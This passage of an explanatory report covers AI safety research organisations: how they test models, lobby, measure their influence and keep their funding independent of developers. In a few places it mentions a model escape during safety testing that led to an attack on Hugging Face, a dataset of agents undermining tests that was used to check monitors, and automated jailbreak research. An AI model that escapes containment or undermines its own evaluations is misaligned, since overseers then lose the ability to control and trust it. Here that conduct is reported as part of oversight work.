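# How AI safety research organisations influence developers, governments and the research community

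## What AI safety research organisations are and what they do

AI safety research organisations are non-profits, outside both AI companies and government, that work mainly to reduce serious risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, and AI systems escaping human control. Their staff test models, publish research, grade companies, advise officials, campaign for laws and train newcomers. Most are small. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), probably the best known of those that test models, employs fewer than 50 people full-time, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

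AI safety research organisations achieve their results through decisions that other people make. They do not train the most capable general-purpose models themselves. Frontier developers do, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and a non-profit cannot order them to do anything.

### Where the boundaries lie

Company safety teams and government institutes do similar work. A company team may run almost the same experiments. Anthropic's risk assessment teams, for example, study many of the dangers that METR studies, in the same models, but they answer to Anthropic's management, which also decides what they may publish. An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests advanced models and advises ministers or agencies. Britain set up the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. It works closely with the non-profits, and METR lists it as both a partner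 and a funder.

University centres resemble AI safety research organisations even more closely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Its researchers study, among other things, how a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. It has the aims of an AI safety research organisation, but it belongs to a university, and its senior members are professors who also teach and supervise students. General digital-rights groups are independent non-profits, as AI safety research organisations are, but their main concern is different. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, founded in 1990, defends privacy and free expression, and takes up AI mostly where it affects them.

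Goodfire, a San Francisco company, does AI safety research but falls outside the definition of a safety research organisation, because investors own it and one of them is a frontier developer. It works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and gives its mission as building "the next generation of safe and powerful AI". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI chose it in November 2026 as one of four outside assessors, together with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings there, and the blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Its *Announcing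 our 50M Series A* lists Anthropic among the investors, and SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reported that a further funding round had valued the company at $1.25 billion by February 2026.

Apollo Research also moved from non-profit to for-profit status in January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation. Until then it had worked under a fiscal sponsor, an established non-profit that lends its legal status to a project. Apollo Research (2026) argued that demand for its tests was growing and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it at scale. It now has outside investors and a separate team that builds monitoring tools for AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own). To protect its purpose, it has reserved one board seat, with another to follow as the board grows, for directors who are independent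 of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Apollo's evaluators still do much the same job as METR's.

### What they produce

The organisations sort fairly well by their main product, although few stick to one.

Some organisations mainly do technical research. Redwood Research, in Berkeley, studies how to get useful work from an AI model safely even if the model is trying to subvert the people using it. The Alignment Research Center, also in Berkeley, looks for mathematical ways to explain and predict what a neural network will do. The Center for AI Safety, in San Francisco, does several kinds of work. Its researchers and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found a way to automatically generate text that gets past chatbots' safeguards, and the center has also run a computing cluster for other safety researchers.

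A second group carries out third-party evaluations, in which people who do not work for a developer assess its models or the company itself. METR focuses on what AI agents can do and, increasingly, on whether they might take actions that no human intended. Its best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. SecureBio covers biological risks. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has agreed to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

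Ratings organisations focus more on assessing companies than models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk, and The Midas Project, an American watchdog, tracks whether developers keep their public promises.

Policy analysts produce reports, proposals and policy submissions, which are written responses to a government's public request for comments. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began in Oxford, is one of the older groups. AVERI, a newer one, works on how outside audits of AI companies should operate. In 2025, the policy non-profit Fathom proposed that governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would check whether AI developers meet safety criteria. Analysis can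 easily become advocacy, as it did when Fathom then helped draft language for a bill in Congress that provides for IVOs.

Advocacy groups openly campaign for particular laws. Encode lists among its recent wins New York's RAISE Act, which requires frontier developers to be open about their safety practices, and Illinois SB 315, which requires outside audits. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sister organisation of the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

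Training organisations supply people to all the others. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for a few months of supervised research, and BlueDot Impact runs online courses for people considering a move into the field. Their work is a large part of what insiders call field-building, which means efforts to enlarge or organise a research field, including fellowships, prizes, venues and shared agendas.

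### From one institute to a sudden demand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the oldest of these organisations, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 to hasten the arrival of machine superintelligence. Within a few years he concluded that such a machine would be dangerous unless someone first worked out how to give it safe goals. The institute turned to that problem, and in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

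Mainstream AI researchers took up the subject in large numbers only between 2015 and 2017. The Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, brought academics and company researchers together at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Soon afterwards, Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, which it distributed as research grants. A second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced a list of 23 principles for AI. Russell's Berkeley centre opened between the two conferences, with about $5.6 million over five years from Good Ventures, a foundation that has since given far more to the field.

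More organisations started in 2022 and 2023, as chatbots made AI's progress widely visible. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022. Hundreds of professors and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed its one-sentence statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and started what became METR, at first working alone within the Alignment Research Center. METR became independent in December 2023. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, Barnes said that a neutral third party ought to be developing tests, and that she expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside OpenAI. METR's early work helped shape the first frontier safety policies, in which developers publicly state which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Apollo Research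 started in 2023.

For the next few years developers worked with outside evaluators only in limited ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during safety testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to help reconstruct what had happened, and Redwood Research joined the investigation. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with office space, equipment and internal access close to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly followed. Late that month President Donald Trump presented a voluntary accord that encouraged companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. METR had already announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. In October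 CNBC wrote that the evaluators had been a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry only two months earlier.

### What developers, governments and researchers can give or refuse

Frontier developers control outsiders' access to their models. Anyone can pay to test a released model, but only the developer can provide a model before release, a version without its safeguards, or the record of its reasoning. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied all of these. It also required that its communications and legal staff review and approve METR's published account. Developers may also insist on redacting information from an assessment before publication.

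Evaluators rely on developers to give them access to private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Some testers told Axios that they now had days with a new model instead of weeks, and others had to share one rate-limited connection with rival testers. Chan attributed both problems to access being voluntary. Even a developer that grants extensive access can withhold important information. Six METR staff work inside Anthropic with access roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

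Governments can legally require developers to accept outside scrutiny that would otherwise be voluntary. From January 1, 2028, Illinois SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to giving qualified outside evaluators adequate access, information and time. Governments also pay for some of the work. METR, for example, has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. But officials can also choose not to act. Trump praised AI executives in autumn 2026 for their "tremendous self-policing", and the White House accord is not legally binding.

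Other researchers supply labour and credibility when they choose to work at a non-profit, build on its methods or sign its warnings. The 2023 extinction statement was influential mainly because of who had signed it. Labour is currently scarcer than credibility. Barnes has complained that METR cannot hire enough researchers even with its new money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Developers compete for the same people and for the field's outside critics. Hashim (2026) pointed out in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor of economics, philosophy or political science. Hashim suspected that such people are drawn even more by access than by pay, because the most important decisions are made inside the companies.

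The three audiences affect one another. Officials take an evaluator more seriously if it has had inside access to a developer, and a developer has more reason to grant that access if a legislature may soon require it. An organisation's theory of change is its account of how its work is meant to lead to the outcome it wants, and most such accounts involve at least two of these audiences. METR's is that measurement produces published evidence, which helps companies, governments and the public make better decisions. The steps in a theory of change may not happen as planned, and an organisation's contribution can be hard to measure. Encode says that it helped to pass SB 315, and its staff stood beside the governor at the signing, but their presence does not show how large Encode's counterfactual effect was (the difference between what happened and what would have happened without Encode).

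### Charities, advocacy groups and the limits on lobbying

In the United States, an organisation's tax status determines how much it may lobby. The usual form is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which pays no income tax on its charitable work and whose donors can deduct their gifts. It may do only limited lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns (Chung, 2024, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, Congressional Research Service).

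The IRS, the US tax authority, defines lobbying more narrowly than people usually do, as attempts to influence legislation in Congress, state legislatures or local councils. This includes contacting legislators about a bill, urging the public to contact them, and publicly advocating a bill's adoption, for example by endorsing SB 315. It doesn't include contacting executive agencies, so a charity can send a federal agency any number of policy submissions on AI testing without using its lobbying allowance. Educational meetings and materials on public policy are also exempt from the limit.

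The limit on a charity's lobbying depends on which of two tests applies. By default, the IRS considers whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of the charity's activities, taking into account all the circumstances, including volunteers' hours. This test has no numerical limit, and a charity that lobbies too much in a single year may lose its tax exemption. Most charities can instead choose a spending test, described in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*. Under this test, a charity may spend on lobbying 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its annual spending on exempt purposes, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million.

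| Annual spending on exempt purposes | Lobbying limit | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | 15% |
| $10 million | $650,000 | 6.5% |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |

A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit in one year owes a 25 percent tax on the excess, and loses its tax exemption only if it lobbies excessively over four years. The spending test is clear and gives small groups plenty of room, but the limit becomes more restrictive as an organisation grows. Private foundations, which fund much of the field, face a stricter rule. Federal regulations reproduced by FindLaw impose a tax on any lobbying expenditure they make.

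Organisations that want to lobby without limit use section 501(c)(4), the form for social welfare groups. According to the IRS, such a group may make lobbying its sole activity, provided the legislation relates to its purposes. It may also take part in election campaigns, as long as this is not its primary activity. Donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. A charity that loses its status through too much lobbying cannot then become a 501(c)(4), so an organisation that wants to do research and influence legislation is better off setting up two bodies from the start. The Center for AI Safety (2025) is a 501(c)(3), and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a 501(c)(4).

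501(c)(4) groups can also keep their donors' names private. Public First Action, an AI safety group of this type, gives money to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but must disclose their donors. When the money comes through a 501(c)(4), the original donors can stay hidden. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the group for this.

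## How to tell whether an organisation changed anything

To tell whether an AI safety research organisation changed anything, a funder or critic needs to know how the organisation expected its work to matter, and then needs evidence that would look different if the work had had no effect. An organisation can work carefully for years without altering one decision at a company or in a government, and it can join a successful campaign that would have succeeded without it.

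### Theories of change and where they break

The steps in a theory of change form a chain, and each depends on the ones before it. METR's chain ends, in the words of METR's mission, with a world that can "avoid catastrophic mistakes". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes part of the middle. Research on what AI agents can do, on how to monitor them and on the risk from the whole industry would each "feed directly into company risk management and government risk tracking". For that to reduce risk, at least five things have to go right:

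1. Developers give METR enough access to test their models.
2. METR measures the models' abilities accurately.
3. People who make decisions at companies and in government read the results and believe them.
4. Those people do something they would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a release.
5. What they do makes a catastrophe less likely.

If each step had a 70 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed only about 17 percent of the time. Any step can fail, for example because developers refuse access or measurements go out of date. Most of the tasks behind METR's time-horizon estimates took people eight hours or less, and by November 2025 frontier models could already complete many of them, so METR was building longer ones. Investors may read the results more eagerly than regulators do. METR itself warns that the fourth step could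 break down if some decision-makers see the danger but don't work together to avert it. A company might believe a warning and still release its model because it expects its rivals to release theirs.

### Output, uptake, decision, outcome

Evidence about an organisation's influence comes in four stages. An output is something the organisation produces, such as a report. Uptake is when someone else cites, copies or uses it. A decision is an action by a company or legislature, and an outcome is a fall in risk.

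In autumn 2025 METR published an output, a dataset of AI agents behaving in ways that undermine tests. Britain's AI Security Institute used the dataset to check how reliably different monitors catch such behaviour, which was uptake. A decision would be a developer switching monitors because of the institute's results. An outcome would be the new monitor stopping dangerous actions that the old one had missed.

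The evidence gets weaker at each stage, from outputs to uptake, decisions and outcomes. An organisation can count its own outputs. Uptake is publicly visible only if users acknowledge the source, and officials often do not. People usually make decisions in private and for several reasons, and their memories fade. Outcomes are the hardest to assess because success means that something did not happen. A year without an AI catastrophe is weak evidence that any organisation's work helped if a catastrophe was unlikely that year anyway. Experts may also disagree about whether a change raises or lowers the risk. A commenter on Thomas-Walters (2026), *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, noted that people in the field still disagree about whether RLHF, a standard way of training chatbots on human ratings, has been good or bad for safety.

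A decision can also be reversed or weakened before it has much effect. In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and Schmitt contrasted American airline deregulation, which lasted, with the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which was gradually undone. Illinois legislators could likewise weaken SB 315 before its first audits.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given organisation, so its effect is always an estimate. Teles and Schmitt compared two large American campaigns that used similar methods. The campaign for health care reform ended in a law in 2010, while the campaign to cap carbon emissions never got its bill to the Senate floor. They thought luck might explain much of the difference. They also observed that many groups claim to be the decisive force behind any new law, although no law is the work of one group.

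Even with perfect information, the counterfactual effects of individual organisations may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose four groups each did something essential to passing a bill. Each can truthfully claim the law's whole benefit as its counterfactual effect, because the bill would have failed without that group. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* points out that these claims can't be added together, because the groups jointly produced the benefit of one law, not four. If either of two groups could have got the bill passed alone, neither had any counterfactual effect individually, because the bill would have passed without it, but the two together did have an effect.

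The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting. It gives each group the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the groups could have joined. With four essential groups, only the last to join adds anything. Each is last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets a quarter of the credit. With two interchangeable groups, each gets half. The shares always add up to the total, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Shapley values* explains. But the calculation requires knowing what every combination of groups would have achieved, which for a real law is guesswork. A fair share of past credit is also not enough for a funder to decide whether to keep a group alive, because that decision depends on what would happen without the group, given what the others are likely to do.

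Teles and Schmitt concluded that funders should judge whole organisations and sets of grants over many years instead of trying to score single campaigns. That is sensible for a large funder with time to wait, but it does not solve the problem of checking the particular successes on which an organisation's reputation rests.

### Process tracing

Political scientists test claims of influence by process tracing, the close study of a single case for evidence that favours one explanation over its rivals. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sorts evidence by how much finding it would strengthen a claim and how much failing to find it would weaken the claim.

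A hoop test is one that a true claim has to pass. If a group's draft shaped a law, the drafters must have had a chance to see it before they settled the text. This test rules out a group that sent its draft a week too late, but it doesn't distinguish between groups that sent theirs in time. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising unless the claim were true, such as an odd drafting error that appears only in the group's draft and the law. Finding one nearly proves the claim, but failing to find one weakens it only slightly, because most influence leaves no such trace.

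A single piece of evidence rarely proves one explanation and rules out all the others, so investigators usually eliminate rivals one by one. Collier's running example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which hoop tests clear two human suspects of killing a racehorse's trainer, leaving the horse as the remaining suspect. Elimination works only if the list of possible explanations is complete, which it seldom is in politics. More than one rival explanation can also be true, as Collier acknowledged in a 2019 addendum.

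Both complications arose when Beach and Raimondo (2025), in *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, examined whether a World Bank report had shaped an unnamed country's reform plan. A think tank in the country had reached similar conclusions, and some early evidence suggested that its ideas had mattered more. The evaluators arranged successive drafts by date and found that many of the ideas in the Bank's early drafts were missing from the think tank's earlier papers but appeared in its later report. Bank staff also recalled meeting the think tank about once a month. The evaluators concluded that the Bank had very probably influenced the plan, partly through the think tank. The dated drafts are good evidence, but the evaluators were unable to interview the national officials involved, and the study was for the Bank's own evaluation group.

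The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* acknowledges that process tracing cannot measure the size of an effect. The method also takes considerable time, and a finding about one case may not apply to others.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a group claims its draft shaped a new law. Before comparing the texts, an investigator gives the claim a 30 percent chance of being true (the prior). The investigator then finds long matching passages, and puts the chance of such a close match at 80 percent if the draft shaped the law and 10 percent if it did not, since the law's drafters might have arrived at similar wording independently.

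Now imagine 100 such claims. In 30 of them the draft really did shape the law, and 24 of those 30 show matching text. In the other 70 it did not, but 7 show matching text anyway. That makes 31 matches, and the claim is true in 24 of them, or about 77 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, does the same calculation in one line:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

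Suppose instead that everyone working on the subject, including the law's drafters, had copied from the same earlier model bill. Matching text is then 40 percent likely even if the group had no influence. Of the 70 false claims, 28 now show a match, so only 24 of the 52 matches, or 46 percent, are real cases of influence. A claim based on the same matching passages is now more likely to be false than true.

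The investigator could still support the claim by finding a detail in the law, such as an unusual threshold, that appears in the group's draft but not in the model bill. Such a detail might end up in the law only 20 percent of the time if the group had influence, but 1 percent of the time if it had none. The table shows how each kind of evidence, taken alone, would change the 30 percent prior.

| Evidence | Likely if the claim is true | Likely if it is false | Chance the claim is true if found | Chance the claim is true if not found |
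|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching text, no common source | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Matching text, common source | 80% | 40% | 46% | 12.5% |
| Detail unique to the group's draft | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

The unique detail serves as a smoking-gun test, since finding it almost proves the claim and not finding it changes little. Matching text is closer to a hoop test, where failing counts strongly against the claim but passing does little to confirm it.

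In a real case, most of the argument will be about how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, also uses matching documents as an example and describes how evaluators get this figure wrong. They may forget that another organisation published something similar, or study one think tank's contacts closely and barely look at the others'. Either mistake makes a match seem more surprising than it was. Befani therefore advises being especially suspicious of a low figure when whoever commissioned the evaluation wants the claim to be true. Befani suggests a prior of 50 percent for an evaluator who wants to set earlier knowledge aside, which would raise the result in the first case from 77 percent to 89 percent. Since so many groups claim to have been decisive, a lower prior seems wiser.

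Specialists disagree about whether to publish such numbers. Beach and Raimondo prefer phrases such as "very probably" unless an evaluator can meaningfully quantify the likelihoods. Befani accepts verbal scales but wants the formula behind them, because people update too little on good evidence. In one experiment, people drew balls from a bag without knowing whether it was mostly red (70 percent) or mostly blue (30 percent red). After 8 red balls in 12 draws, they put the chance that the bag was mostly red at about 70 percent on average, when the right answer was 97 percent. In policy cases, evaluators have to guess the equivalent proportions, so a figure like 77 percent is only as reliable as those guesses, but writing them down at least lets other people dispute them.

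### Self-reports, meeting counts and harm

Often the only account of an organisation's influence is its own. Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research non-profit, states in its *Impact Report 2025* that 80 percent of the Australian government's AI guides for industry were "shaped by Gradient". It also lists 12 advisory boards and working groups and four government submissions. Unlike the submissions, which are outputs, the 80 percent figure is a claim about government decisions. To test it, an outsider would need to compare drafts of the guides from before and after the institute's involvement.

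Asking the people an organisation helped only partly shows what it changed. Thomas-Walters checked 17 AI safety training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Those that discussed their counterfactual effect had asked participants to estimate it. MATS, for example, reported that 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but "possibly" could cover a wide range of likelihoods. Officials and company staff have reasons to flatter an organisation or to deny that it influenced them. Beach and Raimondo advise checking interviews against other kinds of evidence, and warn that two colleagues who give the same account may have agreed on it beforehand.

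Meetings and signatures are easy to count and easy to mistake for results. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024. By May 2026, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, it had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures on a statement calling for binding regulation. The assessment ranked this among the fastest of nine British campaigns, though its writers belong to a community that ControlAI staff helped to found. That is impressive for about three full-time parliamentary staff, but the signatures measure uptake rather than a change in policy. MPs had tabled an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency, but the House of Commons had not yet considered it.

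The other campaigns in the comparison suggest that signatures are a poor guide to decisions. Only 87 MPs signed the People's Pledge, which called for a referendum on EU membership, but Britain later held the referendum. Teles and Schmitt warned that early wins may even set a cause back by mobilising opponents or satisfying politicians that they have already dealt with the problem.

An assessment also has to count any harm the organisation did. *Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026), by someone who built one of METR's test tasks, argues that METR's time-horizon graph has probably increased the risk from AI. In January 2026, two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited the graph's trend as the "one exponential curve to bet on", and the essay infers that the graph drew more money into AI. A commenter replied that METR published the graph only in March 2025, too late to have affected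 many of the models on it, and that the trend reflects technical scaling rather than anyone's will. The reply is convincing about progress before 2025 but does not address investment since then. The Sequoia post is evidence that investors paid attention to the graph, but to show harm, a critic would have to find investment that would not have happened without it. METR's supporters would likewise have to find a safety decision that depended on the graph to show that it helped.

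## Raising money while staying independent

Most AI safety research organisations sell little or nothing, so they depend on gifts, grants and contracts, which they have to win even when they cannot easily prove their influence. Funders gain some influence over what these organisations study and how frankly they report it. Evaluators face the most awkward choice about funding, because the companies they assess could also most easily afford to pay them.

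### Who pays

Foundations funded much of the field's development. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, identify Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as the field's main grantmaker. It started a programme on AI risk in 2016 and had granted $330 million by 2023. The money supported young researchers, conferences, fellowships and many new organisations. After ChatGPT made AI a political subject, Open Philanthropy quickly increased its grants for policy work. The $330 million total predates the recent surge in funding for outside evaluation.

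Pooled funds collect money from many donors and choose the recipients for them. METR names two among its supporters, one run by Longview Philanthropy and the other by Effektiv Spenden, a German group. Some wealthy individuals, including people from the trading firm Jane Street, give directly. Governments contribute through grants and contracts.

Developers can fund outside researchers by buying assessments or making grants. Anthropic, for example, launched a $5 million programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. The programme included model access and technical support, and Anthropic promised that grantees would work fully independently. Developers can also invest in an assessor, as Anthropic did in Goodfire, or try to buy it outright. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned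 it down. For-profit evaluators can also raise money from ordinary investors. CNBC (2026) reported that Vals AI, a start-up that measures how models perform on industry tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026.

### METR's rules about money

METR's fundraising shows that an evaluator can raise large sums from donations. It raised $71 million in the six months to August 2026, about five times its contributions for all of 2024, although donors may pay out these commitments over several years. The total was also more than a fifth of what Open Philanthropy had granted to the whole field by 2023. METR plans to spend the money on studies of autonomous capabilities, tests of monitoring systems, risk assessments and investigations of incidents, according to its summary of the announcement.

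Much of the money has to go on staff. In an earlier appeal for donations in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies made recruiting harder. An evaluator that refuses developers' money therefore has to find donors willing to fund salaries that compete with those developers pay.

METR accepts no payment for assessing models, and CNBC reported that it took none from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. It also cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Including donations made at their direction means an employee cannot get around the rule by asking a foundation or a friend to give instead.

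The rule on employees used to be looser. At the time of her appeal, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR could therefore have relied on people whose wealth might depend on the companies it was assessing. The present ban is much safer, although it excludes potential donors who are unusually rich and interested in METR's work.

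The ban does not cover everyone with a stake in a developer. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that critics, including David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work at METR, and Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reported that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.

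Rules about funding also don't cover personal relationships. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its assessments had close personal relationships with company employees. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR weighs the skills a project needs against the potential for bias. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths professionally with the companies. That is probably right for a field this small, and it makes disclosure more important because METR cannot easily find qualified people without such connections.

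METR's public funding raises fewer concerns about its independence. Its contract with the European AI Office provides only a small part of its income. Neither the Office nor Britain's AI Security Institute sells AI models, so their payments give METR no obvious reason to assess developers leniently.

### Is free model use a financial tie?

METR does accept free access to AI models from the companies it assesses. This access is valuable because developers usually charge by the token, a small chunk of text, and an AI agent working for hours can use a great many. METR acknowledges receiving "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes wrote that several developers provided free access even when METR was not carrying out a particular assessment.

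METR's free use of AI companies' products is a financial tie, because METR would otherwise have to buy the tokens or do less work. In a disclosure that NPR quoted, METR acknowledged that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to have "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

How much the tie matters depends on what METR does with the tokens. Free tokens for an assessment are part of the access that any assessor needs. A financial auditor does not pay a client to look at its accounts, and it would be odd for METR's donors to pay OpenAI for the chance to test its models. But if METR uses free tokens for everyday programming, they are closer to a subsidy, since METR could buy them like any other customer.

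Even if METR paid full price, it would still depend on developers for permission to test their unreleased models. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* describes METR's assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, but lists its work on DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download, as having had "no company involvement". To judge how serious the subsidy is, a funder could ask METR what its free use of each company's models would cost at list prices, and whether it could afford the bill if one of the companies stopped providing it.

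### Fees and the fear of losing work

The main objection to letting developers pay evaluators is that an evaluator worried about its next contract will soften its findings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor deciding whether to publish an unfavourable report might ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, warned that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". The incentive is real, though Freedman also has a cause to promote, since Fathom campaigns for a licensing system.

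A developer can influence an evaluator it pays without making a threat. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from one developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client from 10 percent to 40 percent. The report would cost the evaluator an expected $1.2 million a year (30 percent of $4 million), and its managers would know this before anyone started writing.

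Apollo Research nevertheless thinks developers should pay. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argued that evaluation should model itself on larger, established industries, and said that it generally asks for fair market pay until better mechanisms exist. It set four conditions:

- Its pay may not depend on the outcome of the work.
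- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of that evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

These conditions make it hard for a developer to buy a particular result. They do less to reduce the fear of losing the next contract, which would remain even if Apollo followed all four perfectly. Having many clients would help more, but only a handful of companies train frontier models.

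Defenders of fees can fairly reply that unpaid evaluators also have something to lose, since METR depends on developers for access just as Apollo does. There is also some evidence that criticising a developer does not end the relationship. In March 2026, METR published vulnerabilities that one of its staff had found in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and Anthropic still had it evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before release that September. But Anthropic had given METR access specifically to look for such weaknesses, and a report that gave Anthropic reason to delay a profitable model would test the relationship much more.

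### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic chose to pay an evaluator directly, naming Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its record six months.

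AFP reported that Anthropic defended the payments by citing the "importance and urgency of this work", but said the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Until then, it plans to vary the arrangements by evaluator. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits that would cover their own costs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

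Accenture has a commercial interest in Anthropic beyond the fee. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, so its evaluators would be looking for serious flaws in a product that Accenture helps to promote. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict.

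More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the announcement calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP, they wanted evaluators, at a minimum, to have no owners or governors from frontier developers, no other significant commercial business with them, and no pay that depends on findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. The conditions would allow evaluators to charge fees, so they are less strict than those METR sets for itself.

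Accenture is better placed than a small non-profit to survive losing Anthropic's evaluation work, because it is a huge firm with many other clients and the agreement leaves it free to evaluate other developers. Faculty's own managers may be more worried about losing a contract of that size. Developers can also control evaluators in ways besides payment. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought a say over what evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

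### Pools and public money

Under pooled funding, several developers would pay into a common fund, and the fund's managers would choose and pay the evaluators. In the invented example above, the developer that disliked the report could no longer take away the evaluator's $4 million by itself. This only works if developers cannot reduce their contributions after a bad report and do not control the managers. A voluntary pool run by the companies would still tend to favour evaluators the whole industry was comfortable with.

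| Who pays | Who can stop paying | Likely pressure on the evaluator | What would reduce it |
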